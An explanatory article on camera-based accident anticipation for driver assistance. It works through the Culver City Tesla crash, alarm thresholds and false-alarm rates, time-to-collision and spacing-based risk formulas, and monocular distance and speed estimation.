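# Camera-based accident anticipation for driver assistance: trajectory prediction, time-to-accident and early warning

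## What camera-based accident anticipation is

Accident anticipation means estimating, from the video seen so far, whether a road accident will happen soon. In camera-based systems, a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen supplies the video, software scores the danger many times a second, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Researchers use the term "ego vehicle" for the vehicle that carries the camera and receives the warning. The main use is driver assistance, where a person still drives and the system only gives a short warning. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) considers drivers who miss a hazard because they are tired or distracted, but who might still brake or steer in time if alerted promptly.

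### One crash on a time line

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following a large SUV or pickup in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Autopilot, Tesla's system for controlling steering and speed, was on. A fire truck was stopped diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. The vehicle in front of the Tesla moved right to go around it. The Tesla stayed in its lane, sped up and hit the fire truck. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's recorded data and described the final seconds in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

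| Event | Seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| Hazard becomes visible: the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals the truck | 3 to 4 |
| Tesla, with nothing left to follow, accelerates from 21 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph | about 3 |
| System alarms | 0.49 |
| Driver reacts | never |
| Driver brakes | never |
| Impact at 30.9 mph | 0 |

The alarm sounded 0.49 seconds before the crash, enough time for the car to travel less than seven metres at that speed. The NTSB concluded that "the warning was too late, particularly for an inattentive driver".

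By a rough calculation, an earlier alarm could have prevented the crash. Assume that the alarm sounds three seconds before impact, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. Braking begins at about 26 mph with 19 metres left, and the car stops in about 10. If the alarm sounds one second later, braking begins with less than seven metres left and the car hits the truck at about 20 mph. These figures are assumed, and this driver, who said he had been eating a bagel, may well have needed more than 1.5 seconds to brake.

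In the Culver City crash, no camera system could have given much more than three or four seconds of warning, because the vehicle in front hid the truck until then. Every accident has such a limit, usually called the anomaly onset, which is the first moment when human annotators judge the coming accident to be visible in the video. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, asked ten people to mark a similar moment in each of 750 dashcam clips of collisions and near-collisions, and kept the second-latest mark. On average it came 1.6 seconds before the event, well short of the time available in Culver City, and it never came more than 4.5 seconds before. In a fair number of clips it came only a few frames before the event, too late for anyone to react. With the average gap and the 1.5-second reaction time assumed above, an alarm at the first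 visible sign would leave a tenth of a second for braking.

The interval between an alarm and the accident that followed has a name of its own, time-to-accident. In Culver City it was 0.49 seconds.

### Detecting, anticipating, warning, braking

Detecting an accident and anticipating one are separate tasks, although researchers often use the same footage for both. Detection concerns an accident that has already begun. *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation*, a survey by Fang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), defines it as finding the time span and image region in which the accident occurs. A detector may use the whole recording, including the aftermath. Detection is still useful a second after impact. For example, cars already have automatic crash notification, which needs no camera and contacts emergency services once an air bag has deployed or the car has slowed violently.

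An anticipation system has to predict an accident before it happens, using only the frames recorded so far. A prediction that comes a second late can be useless. Moura and colleagues point out that a missed accident goes unprevented, while a needless alarm can cause sudden braking, which carries its own risks.

Systems also differ in whether the driver or the car acts on the estimate. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to an impending collision ahead, but such systems "do not take action to avoid a crash", according to *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works the brakes. One kind, dynamic brake support, adds force when the driver is braking too gently to avoid the crash. The other, crash imminent braking, applies the brakes when the driver has not braked at all. The Tesla in Culver City had both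 FCW and AEB, but the AEB never activated. Tesla told investigators that its AEB needed the radar and the camera to agree before it would brake. AEB systems generally have difficulty with a stationary vehicle that suddenly comes into view.

AEB does not have to wait for the driver to brake, so it can act later than a warning, when the collision is nearly certain. A warning has to come earlier, when the road users involved may still act differently, so it will be wrong more often. This is the basic difficulty of accident anticipation for driver assistance. In the United States, a standard recorded in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires FCW, AEB and a pedestrian version of AEB on all new light vehicles.

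### What a camera gives

A camera records a flat image and does not measure distance or speed directly. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up or down and Z metres ahead appears at image position (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Because X and Y are divided by Z, objects of different sizes at different distances can look the same size in the image. With f = 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres ahead is 1,000 × 1.8 / 30 = 60 pixels wide, and so is a lorry 2.4 metres wide and 40 metres ahead. Growth in the image shows that a vehicle is getting closer, but not how fast. If the width increases from 60 to 72 pixels over the next second, the car has come 5 metres closer, but the lorry has come 6.7 metres closer.

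Software therefore has to estimate distance using knowledge from outside the image, and each method relies on assumptions that fail on some roads. It can assume that the road is flat and calculate distance from where a vehicle's wheels meet it. It can also use a typical vehicle width or a neural network trained to estimate depth. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) uses the regulated size of licence plate characters, a method that fails when the plate is missing, unreadable or at a steep angle to the camera.

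Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) avoid the problem but cost more. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) puts an automotive camera at 20 to 50 dollars in volume production, a radar unit at 100 to 300 and a lidar unit at 500 to 5,000. The paper argues for using cameras, but there is not much doubt that they are the cheapest of the three. Most new vehicles already have a forward camera for lane keeping, and owners of old vehicles can attach a portable one to the windscreen. However, *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Chitraranjan, Vipulananthan and Sritharan (2025), reports that camera-only systems are less robust than systems that combine several kinds of sensor.

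Another advantage of cameras is that dashcams, the small cameras drivers mount to record their journeys, have filmed many crashes that a computer can learn from. Cameras from Nexar, a dashcam company, save a clip whenever they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration, and the company's annotators went through hundreds of thousands of these clips to assemble a public set of 1,500.

Few public dashcam datasets are well suited to accident anticipation. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (Zhou, 2026) compares ten and finds that most were designed for recognising or locating an accident once it is visible. Zhou reports that only the Nexar dataset marks when a developing hazard first becomes recognisable, but MM-AU, a large collection outside the comparison, labels the moment an anomaly appears. Zhao and colleagues, who trained on MM-AU,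 found some of those labels too early and others too late.

### Two designs and a short history

The staged design splits the job into steps that a person could follow. A detector draws a box round each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in each frame. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame to give each object a path. A predictor extends each path into the next few seconds, and a final rule decides whether any two paths lead to a collision. Simpler versions skip the prediction and warn when the distance to another vehicle or the time-to-collision (the time until two road users would meet if they kept to their present motion) falls below a threshold. Most of the 31 systems that Chitraranjan and colleagues reviewed compute some such measure of threat. These systems need crash footage only for testing, not for training, and an engineer can look up which car and which distance caused an alarm.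 The weakness of the staged design is that errors in one step affect the steps after it. For example, if the detector misses a motorcycle in the rain, no later step can recover it.

The learned design uses a neural network to turn video into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each moment. Developers train the network on clips that end in an accident and clips that do not. They usually label every frame of an accident clip 1 and every frame of a safe clip 0, and give the most weight to the frames closest to the crash. No step has to measure distance in metres. Some of these networks still run an object detector first and learn from the objects it finds, so the designs overlap somewhat. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) instead uses features of the whole scene, largely because extracting features for every object takes a lot of computation for a system that has to run in real time.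 Learned networks depend on the supply of crash videos, and their scores come without an explanation.

The staged design is the older of the two. In 1997, *Vehicle Tracking with Applications* argued that falling prices made it feasible to put a vision system in a car to warn of impending collisions, but much of the work in the early 2000s used fixed cameras looking down on roads. *Traffic accident prediction using 3-D model-based vehicle tracking* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2004) matched vehicles' paths in surveillance video against learned patterns of motion. In Minnesota, Atev, Masoud and colleagues (2004), in *Real-Time Collision Warning and Avoidance at Intersections*, tracked vehicles through a junction and reported every pair that would collide within a set time if both held their velocity. They did not settle how the prediction would be used to prevent the crash. The move to dashcams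 came with *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which trained a network on crash clips from the web, mostly from Taiwan. Fang and colleagues say that researchers also turned away from distance rules because, from the driver's seat, road users constantly block one another and physical distances become infeasible to measure. That overstates the difficulty, because many of the in-car systems in the 2025 review measure distances anyway, but the learned design has dominated dashcam research since. The latest models start from very large networks pre-trained on general video, and *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to control when to alert the driver.

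### Counting alarms

Whichever design produces the score, someone has to choose the alarm threshold, the score at which the alarm sounds. To show the consequences of that choice, the table below scales the 2016 dashcam model's test result down to 100 clips, of which 35 end in an accident and 65 show safe driving.

| | Accident clips | Safe clips | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 | 22 | 50 |
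| No alarm | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real accidents for which the system gave an alarm (28 of 35, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of safe clips that set off an alarm (22 of 65, or 34%). Precision, which many papers report instead, is the share of alarms that were right (28 of 50, or 56%). Chan and colleagues published the recall and precision, and the false alarm rate follows from those two figures and the make-up of their test set, 165 accident clips and 301 safe ones.

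Raising the threshold makes the system sound fewer alarms on both kinds of clip. It might then catch 21 of the 35 accidents and sound on only 5 of the 65 safe clips, for a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 8%. Neither setting is inherently right. Recall means very little without the false alarm rate, since a system that always sounds the alarm has a recall of 100%.

In the plain sense, a false alarm is one that sounds when no collision is developing. Zhao and colleagues also count alarms in accident videos that sound before the hazard has appeared, because whatever triggered them was unrelated to the crash. A nuisance alarm warns of a real conflict that the driver has already seen and is dealing with. Clip counts tend to miss nuisance alarms. Of the 750 positive clips in the Nexar set, 350 are near-collisions, and an alarm in one of these counts as a success even if the driver was already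 braking.

Drivers would notice the number of false alarms per hour rather than the false alarm rate, which is the share of safe clips that set off the alarm. The clips in the 2016 test last five seconds, so an hour of driving holds 720 of them, and a 34% false alarm rate would mean about 240 false alarms an hour. The figure would probably be lower on ordinary roads, which are calmer than the crowded Taiwanese streets in those clips, but it would have to fall a long way for drivers to accept it. Zhao and colleagues give more than one false alarm a minute as an example of what drivers will not accept, which on five-second clips corresponds to a false alarm rate above about 8%.

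## Distance and time-to-collision tests, and why they raise false alarms

The simplest alarms calculate a value from the current distance to another road user, and usually one or two current speeds, and compare it with a threshold. Road safety researchers have developed such formulas since the 1970s, at first to count conflicts, meaning encounters in which two road users would collide if neither changed speed or course. They counted conflicts because crashes on any one stretch of road are too rare to study quickly. A formula can misjudge many individual encounters and still correctly show which of two junctions is more dangerous, but a warning system has to judge each encounter correctly.

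### Four formulas and three cases

A fixed-gap test sounds the alarm when the distance d to the other vehicle is less than a set value, say 30 metres. Time headway is that distance divided by the car's own speed v, so h = d/v. It is the time the car would take to reach the other vehicle's current position, and drivers learn it as the two-second rule.

Stopping-distance rules compare the gap d with the distance the car needs to stop. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a) metres, so the ratio of d to v²/(2a) falls below 1 when the car can no longer stop within the gap. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, trace this ratio to 1978 and set a at 5.5 metres per second squared, the top of the usual range for emergency braking. They trace time-to-collision (TTC) to a 1972 paper by Hayward. TTC is d/Δv,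 where Δv is the closing speed, the rate at which the gap is shrinking. If the gap is not shrinking, TTC is infinite.

In three example situations, the driver is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In close following, the car ahead is 25 metres away and moving at the same speed. In the stopped-car case, a stationary car is 60 metres ahead in the driver's lane. In the oncoming case, a car 60 metres away is approaching in the next lane, also at 25 metres per second. Only the stopped car calls for an alarm. The thresholds in the table are round figures chosen for the example.

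| Test | Close following | Stopped car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 30 m | 25 m: alarm | 60 m: silent | 60 m: silent |
| Headway below 2 s | 1.0 s: alarm | 2.4 s: silent | 2.4 s: silent |
| Stopping-distance ratio below 1 | 0.44: alarm | 1.06: silent | 1.06: silent |
| TTC below 3 s | infinite: silent | 2.4 s: alarm | 1.2 s: alarm |
| Right answer | silent | alarm | silent |

The gap, headway and stopping-distance tests give the same figures for the stopped car as for the oncoming one, because none of these formulas contains the other vehicle's speed. They trigger an alarm in close following, where the distance is not changing, but give no warning of a stopped car that the driver will hit in 2.4 seconds unless they brake. They also give no alarm for the oncoming car, but this is partly luck, because 0.6 seconds later the two cars are 30 metres apart and the gap alarm is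 about to sound.

TTC handles close following and the stopped car correctly because it uses relative motion. It fails on the oncoming car, which comes out as twice as urgent as the stopped one. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the two cars pass 1.7 metres apart. The formula includes how fast the distance is shrinking but not where the two paths lead, and until the last moment the distance shrinks almost as fast before a pass as before a head-on crash. On a two-lane road with an oncoming car every ten seconds, this test would raise 360 false alarms an hour.

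Even a false alarm during close following warns of a real risk. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed when the front one brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The rear car hits the front one about three seconds after the braking began, at a relative speed of 10.5 metres per second. TTC is infinite until the front car brakes, and a full second later it has fallen only to about three seconds. TTC can also give little warning in slow, dense traffic, where vehicles are close together at nearly equal speeds. *Minimising Missed and False Alarms*, a study from Delft University of Technology, reports that TTC warnings often miss potential collisions in congestion and raise false alarms during lane changes and parking.

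One remedy is to add acceleration to the formula. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, solve d = Δv·t + ½·Δa·t² for the time t, where Δa is the rate at which the closing speed grows. In the braking example, this gives 2.7 seconds as soon as the front car brakes.

### Choosing a threshold

To stop before a stationary obstacle, a driver travelling at speed v needs a distance of v·r + v²/(2a), where r is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. Dividing by v gives the minimum TTC at which the alarm must sound, r + v/(2a). With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the minimum is 3.3 seconds at 90 km/h and 2.2 seconds at 36 km/h, so no single threshold suits both a motorway and a city street. The alarm for the stopped car in the table sounds at a TTC of 2.4 seconds, which is too late to prevent the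 crash. The driver starts braking with 22.5 metres left and hits the car at about 63 km/h.

Raising the TTC threshold makes the test flag ordinary driving. If a driver slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and stops two metres behind a queue, TTC (the distance to the queue divided by the car's speed) drops to 1.4 seconds shortly before the car stops, although nothing is wrong. This helps to explain why, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), countless events with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely and researchers do not agree on which value signals danger. The paper accepts such measures for ranking events by severity but not for estimating how likely a crash is.

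TTC can still do very well on the kind of event it was made for. Jiao and colleagues tested the formulas on 66 near-crashes from an American study that recorded drivers in instrumented cars. They counted an alarm as a success if it came in the three seconds before the vehicles were closest, and as false if it came in the first three seconds of the recording. With the best threshold for each formula, which was 4.2 seconds for TTC, TTC caught 62 of the 66 with no false alarms, while the stopping-distance ratio caught 38 and raised 17 false alarms.

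The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the formula is reliable, because the safe stretches total little more than three minutes of driving and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same events they then scored. In 64 of the 66 near-crashes the other vehicle was directly ahead or behind, so there was little chance for an oncoming or crossing vehicle to cause a false alarm.

### Errors that come from the camera

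A camera can estimate TTC without measuring distance. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the rate at which the width grows gives the time left before collision. The car and the lorry whose images both grew from 60 to 72 pixels in one second were both five seconds from collision at the end of that second, although the car was 25 metres away and the lorry 33.

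TTC is hard to measure precisely. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the stopped car is 30 pixels wide at 60 metres and 31.3 pixels wide a tenth of a second later. If the software mismeasures that change in width by one pixel, the estimated TTC is 1.3 or 9.9 seconds instead of 2.3. Measuring over a longer interval reduces the error but delays the alarm.

Judging the distance between two road users by their separation in the image causes a different error. Suppose one car is 15 metres ahead in the driver's lane and another is 60 metres ahead in the next lane to the right. The near car extends 60 pixels to either side of the image centre, and the far car covers the strip from 43 to 73 pixels right of it. Their outlines overlap, although the cars are 45 metres apart along the road. If both cars were instead 15 metres ahead, side by side in their lanes with 1.7 metres between them, they would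 be 113 pixels apart in the image. A pixel-based test would flag the first pair as colliding and treat the second, much closer pair as well separated.

Huang, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Physical Depth-aware Early Accident Anticipation*, argue that learned networks have the same problem. Most of them represent interactions between road users by their positions in the flat image, which makes it hard to distinguish a collision from an overlap and leads to false alarms. Huang and colleagues add depth from Depth Anything, a large network trained to estimate it from single images. They compute depth features for each detected road user, and also for the whole frame because some drivers hit a kerb and not another vehicle. The resulting system outperformed earlier ones on public dashcam datasets.

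### Time-to-collision in two dimensions

The false alarm about the oncoming car comes from dividing one distance by one speed. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) defines TTC more generally as the first moment when the areas that two vehicles occupy on the road overlap. Finding that moment requires the vehicles' shapes and their motion both along and across the road.

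For vehicles that point the same way and keep their speed and course, the calculation has two parts:

- **Lengthwise contact.** Divide the gap along the road by the closing speed along the road. The result counts only if the vehicles will also overlap sideways at that moment.
- **Sideways contact.** Divide the gap across the road by the closing speed across the road. The result counts only if the vehicles will also overlap lengthwise at that moment.

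Two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the times that count, and infinite if neither does. For the oncoming car, lengthwise contact would come after 1.2 seconds, but the centre lines of the cars would still be 3.5 metres apart and the cars are only 1.8 metres wide, so that time does not count and the alarm does not sound. Two-dimensional TTC also detects a danger that ordinary TTC misses. If a car alongside, 1.7 metres away, drifts towards the driver at 1 metre per second, two-dimensional TTC is 1.7 seconds, while ordinary TTC is infinite because neither car is gaining on the other.

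Distances must be measured between the outlines of the vehicles, not their centres. For two cars 4.5 metres long, one behind the other and closing at 5 metres per second, measuring between centres adds 0.9 seconds to TTC. In *CitySim* (2022), a dataset of vehicle paths taken from drone video, measuring from outlines revealed more critical conflicts at junctions, and more severe ones, than measuring from centres.

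Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, tested such measures by simulating 30 crashes in which a lorry with a trailer cuts in front of a car. Half were sideswipes and half were rear-end collisions. In one of the sideswipes, ordinary time-to-collision predicted a collision at first, then stopped predicting one about 1.6 seconds before the impact. An existing two-dimensional formula, which treats both vehicles as pointing the same way, predicted a collision in all 30 cases but identified only 7 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes. A new version that allows for the angles of the tractor and the trailer identified 14.

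The new version was also better at timing sideswipes. At 1.38 seconds before impact, a typical driver's response time, its average error was 10%, compared with 32% for the existing formula. For rear-end collisions the existing formula was slightly more accurate, and adding acceleration made little difference for either type of crash. But all 30 encounters ended in a crash, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and the simulator supplied more exact positions than any sensor on a real lorry could.

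Two-dimensional TTC still raises false alarms because it extends each vehicle's present course in a straight line. In the oncoming case, an error of just over three degrees in the other car's estimated heading is enough to turn a safe pass into a predicted crash. On a bend, even an exact heading can produce a false alarm, because an oncoming car that is following its lane points across the driver's lane for a moment. To avoid that error, the system must forecast the path the car will follow, and it can then apply a distance test to that path.

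### Judging a gap against ordinary driving

The Delft researchers measure how unusual the present spacing is, without assuming anything about future motion. Their method learns from recordings of normal traffic how much room road users leave one another in a given situation, described by factors such as their speeds and the direction of approach. It raises an alarm when the room is unusually small for that situation.

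Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, score how unusually close an encounter is for its situation. Let p be the share of encounters in the same situation that have more space than the present one. The score is log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln p). At the typical spacing, p is 0.5 and the score is 0. If 999 encounters in 1,000 have more space, the ratio inside the logarithm is 693 and the score is 2.8. The ratio means that, among 693 similar encounters, there is an even chance that this one is the closest.

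Suppose one driver in five on a busy motorway follows as closely as in the first case of the table, and only one approach in a thousand brings a car within 60 metres of a stationary one at 90 km/h. Close following then scores 0.5 and approaching the stopped car scores 2.8, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Those shares are invented, but the method estimates the real ones from data, without crash recordings.

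The 2024 paper by Jiao and colleagues tested an earlier form of the method, trained on lane changes on German motorways. On the 66 American near-crashes it did about as well as TTC, catching 63 and raising 3 false alarms. The two methods differed sharply on the German lane changes. Among 13,364 of them, both methods flagged the same 67 conflicts, TTC alone flagged 18, and the spacing method alone flagged 665. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the spacing method covers a wider range of conflicts. That is probably right in part, since TTC is infinite unless the two courses cross. But the data don't include labels showing which of the 665 were dangerous, and a spacing as tight as the threshold occurs about once in 17 similar encounters, which would be far too often for a driver warning.

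The 2025 test was much larger, with 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,300 drivers. It counted an alarm as false if the alarm concerned another vehicle during a calm part of the recording. The table gives each method's precision when the threshold is set to catch at least 80% of the events.

| Type of event | Number | Spacing-based score | Two-dimensional TTC |
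|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 95% | 93% |
| Vehicle in adjacent lane | 611 | 70% | 63% |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | 76% | never catches 80% |
| Merging | 29 | 83% | never catches 80% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 80% | never catches 80% |

For rear-end events the methods are nearly equal. For crossing and merging, no threshold lets two-dimensional TTC catch as many as four events in five, presumably because in many of them the danger came from a change of speed or course, which the formula assumes will not happen. All the groups except rear-end and adjacent-lane events are small, though, and the comparison favours the new score in some ways. The new score used information on weather, road surface and the previous 2.5 seconds of motion, which TTC did not. The recordings also do not mark which vehicle the driver nearly hit, so Jiao and colleagues identified it by a vote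 among the methods and dropped events without a clear winner. Variants of the new score outnumbered the older formulas in that vote.

A simpler version of the spacing-based score, which used only current motion and was trained on German motorway data, also outperformed two-dimensional TTC across all events combined, but it did not warn earlier. With each method at its most accurate threshold, the median alarm came 2.6 seconds before the closest approach for the spacing-based score and 2.8 seconds before it for two-dimensional TTC.

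*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that scores based on how unusual a gap is have no direct link to whether a collision follows. If most drivers on a road follow one second behind the car in front, a one-second gap scores as normal there, however little room it leaves for braking. Jiao (2026), in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, concludes that there is no hard boundary between safe and unsafe encounters, only a scale of risk that shifts with place and time. A warning system still has to set a threshold on that scale. A camera-based system would also have to rely on estimated distances, whereas the SHRP2 cars measured the road ahead with radar and the German data came from drones.

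### Why engineers keep the simple tests

The formulas need very little computation. Even the two-dimensional calculation for a lorry with a trailer takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second, according to Behera and colleagues, while a collision avoidance system has to update its answer roughly every tenth of a second. An engineer can also work out on paper where a formula will fail, as in the three cases above. *Observe Before You Alert* proposes a far more elaborate system but acknowledges that these measures are easy to interpret and useful in car-following and lane changes.

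These tests are also useful for checking other systems because they are transparent. Gong and Wang, working with Volvo Buses, examined 123 occasions on which AEB had braked a city bus. They classed an activation as false if TTC was above a limit or if the driver did not press the brake within 1.2 seconds. The limit was the larger of 1.4 seconds and v/(2a), where v is the bus's speed and a is a gentle braking rate of 3 m/s², so it rises with speed above about 30 km/h. By these rules 63 activations were false, 21 on TTC alone, 21 on the driver's response alone and 21 on both.

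The rule based on the driver's response is doubtful, because a driver who has not seen the danger does not brake. The Culver City driver never braked, so under that rule an emergency stop for the fire truck would have counted as a false alarm. The TTC rule does not depend on what the driver noticed, and anyone with the recordings can recompute its result.

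## Predicting where vehicles will go from camera images

Trajectory prediction is forecasting the future positions of road users from their past motion and surroundings. The prediction horizon is how many seconds ahead the forecast reaches. A good forecast can avoid the false alarms that come from assuming every vehicle will continue straight on its present course. With a single camera, though, the system must first detect and track road users and estimate their distance and speed, and errors from each step carry over into the forecast.

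*Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (Phillips, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) presents a complete system built with a webcam, a gaming laptop and mostly simple geometry. The insurer Allstate funded the work, and the paper lists insurance pricing and collision warning as possible uses.

### Detection and tracking

The detector Phillips and colleagues used was an existing neural network trained on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. It took about 121 milliseconds per frame, while all the other steps together took about 4. The whole system processed 5.6 frames a second.

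For each vehicle, the tracker scatters guesses around the previous position and shifts them by the vehicle's latest movement. It then weights each guess by how well it fits the newly detected boxes, and draws the next set of guesses from the heavily weighted ones. Phillips and colleagues had no labelled video to test the tracker on, so they measured its speed and judged its accuracy by eye.

Tracking mistakes can produce large errors in estimated speed. If the tracker confuses a car 30 metres away with one 40 metres away, the car seems to jump 10 metres in 0.18 seconds, a speed of 200 km/h. Fang and colleagues warn that detection and tracking may fail completely in accident footage, because the people and vehicles involved change shape quickly in the image and may be only partly visible.

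### Distance from one camera

Phillips and colleagues calculate distance from the point where a vehicle meets the road:

distance = camera height × focal length ÷ pixels below the horizon

The pixel count runs from the horizon down to the bottom edge of the vehicle's box. The formula follows from similar triangles, since the ratio of the camera's height to the vehicle's distance equals the ratio of the pixel count to the focal length. With a camera 1.3 metres above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the bottom edge of the box for a car 50 metres away is 1.3 × 1,000 / 50 = 26 pixels below the horizon.

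At 27 pixels the formula gives 48.1 metres and at 25 it gives 52, so one pixel of error changes the estimated distance by about 2 metres. This error grows with the square of the distance. The last column of the table shows the resulting speed error if the software compares two distances measured a tenth of a second apart and one is off by a pixel.

| True distance | Pixels below horizon | Distance error from one pixel | Speed error over 0.1 s |
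|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 130 | 0.08 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 25 m | 52 | 0.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 50 m | 26 | 1.9 m | 19 m/s |
| 100 m | 13 | 7.7 m | 77 m/s |

Phillips and colleagues tested the formula only at short range. For stationary vehicles at ten distances between 5 and 15 metres, the average error was 13 centimetres. In a test on the move, between 10 and 15 metres, errors ranged from 2 to 45 centimetres, although the reference distance was estimated from the vehicle's apparent width in the same camera. These are good results, but a driver approaching a stopped car at 90 km/h covers 15 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a useful warning requires estimating distances several times longer.

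The formula also assumes a flat road and a known horizon. If a car is 50 metres ahead, on road 30 centimetres higher than the road under the camera, it appears 20 pixels below the horizon and the formula gives a distance of 65 metres. If the camera tilts by a tenth of a degree, as it might on a small bump, the horizon moves by 1.7 pixels and the estimate changes by more than 3 metres.

Engineers have long known about these problems. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) calculated limits on how accurately one camera can measure distance and speed for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007) later proposed a remedy in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance cameras. They point out that averaging the distance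 over several frames makes little sense because the distance is changing, whereas the vehicle's real width stays the same.

Their method has two steps:

- **Estimate the width.** In each frame, the real width is the width in pixels times the camera height, divided by the pixels below the horizon. For the car at 50 metres, this is 36 × 1.3 / 26 = 1.8 metres. The software combines these estimates over many frames.
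- **Calculate the distance.** The distance is the focal length times the combined width, divided by the current width in pixels.

A bump that tilts the camera disturbs one of the many width estimates but hardly affects the final distance, because the second step does not use the horizon. For pedestrians, the method uses height instead of width, because a person's width in the image changes as they turn.

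The characters on licence plates also have a fixed height. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* uses this height to estimate distance and reports an error below 0.13 metres. The method probably works best at close range, because a character 7 centimetres high would be 7 pixels tall at 10 metres on the example camera and only 1.4 pixels at 50 metres.

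Neural networks can estimate depth from a single image without relying on a licence plate or a flat road. In *Real-time Accident Anticipation for Autonomous Driving Through Monocular Depth-Enhanced 3D Modeling*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the estimated depth at the centre of each vehicle's box as the vehicle's third coordinate. They describe the result as a real-world distance, but their formula leaves the other two coordinates in pixels. Converting the sideways position to metres requires multiplying it by the depth and dividing by the focal length.

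### Speed, and why it needs filtering

Phillips and colleagues calculate relative speed as the change in distance between frames divided by the time between them. They assume that the distances contain little noise and leave filtering to future work. This assumption is reasonable at 5 to 15 metres, but at 50 metres it can lead to false alarms. For example, a car 50 metres ahead may be moving at the same speed as the driver when the detector places the bottom of the car's bounding box one pixel too low in a single frame. At ten frames a second, the car then seems to be approaching at 18.5 metres per second, and TTC drops from infinity to 2.6 seconds.

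The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement. Suppose the filter estimates that a car is 50 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second. It predicts a distance of 49 metres a tenth of a second later, but the camera then measures 51. If the filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.2, the new estimate is 49.4 metres, and the estimated speed changes slightly too. A higher weight lets more noise through, while a lower one delays the system's response when the car ahead brakes. Stein and colleagues vary the weight with the vehicle's size in the image, because measurements of distant vehicles are less reliable.

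A longer history also helps. *Camera-based vehicle velocity estimation from monocular video* (Kampelmühler, Müller and Feichtenhofer, 2018) trained small neural networks to estimate relative speed from two seconds of freeway dashcam video. The networks received only the changing position and size of each vehicle's bounding box. On 375 test vehicles the typical error was 1.12 metres per second, compared with 0.71 for the combined lidar and radar system that supplied the reference speeds.

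The error grew with distance. The square roots of the squared errors reported by Kampelmühler and colleagues are about 0.35 metres per second below 20 metres, 0.73 between 20 and 45 metres, and 1.8 beyond that. The 1.12 figure weights the three ranges equally. Adding estimated depth and optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames) slightly worsened the overall result and cut the processing rate from about 100 frames a second to 2.

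Even the error beyond 45 metres is small in an urgent case, changing TTC by about 0.2 seconds for a driver approaching a stationary car 60 metres ahead at 90 km/h. But vehicles in flowing freeway traffic seldom differ in speed by that much, so the networks' training data probably included few such cases. Waiting for two seconds of history would also have used up much of the time available in the Culver City crash, where the fire truck was visible for only three or four seconds beforehand.

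### Time-to-collision from image growth

The rate at which a vehicle's image grows gives TTC without distance or speed. If the image grows by a factor S between two frames, the distance has shrunk by the same factor. Call the later distance Z and the time between frames Δt. The earlier distance was S × Z, so the vehicle came closer by (S − 1) × Z in that time. Dividing Z by the closing speed gives:

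TTC = Δt ÷ (S − 1)

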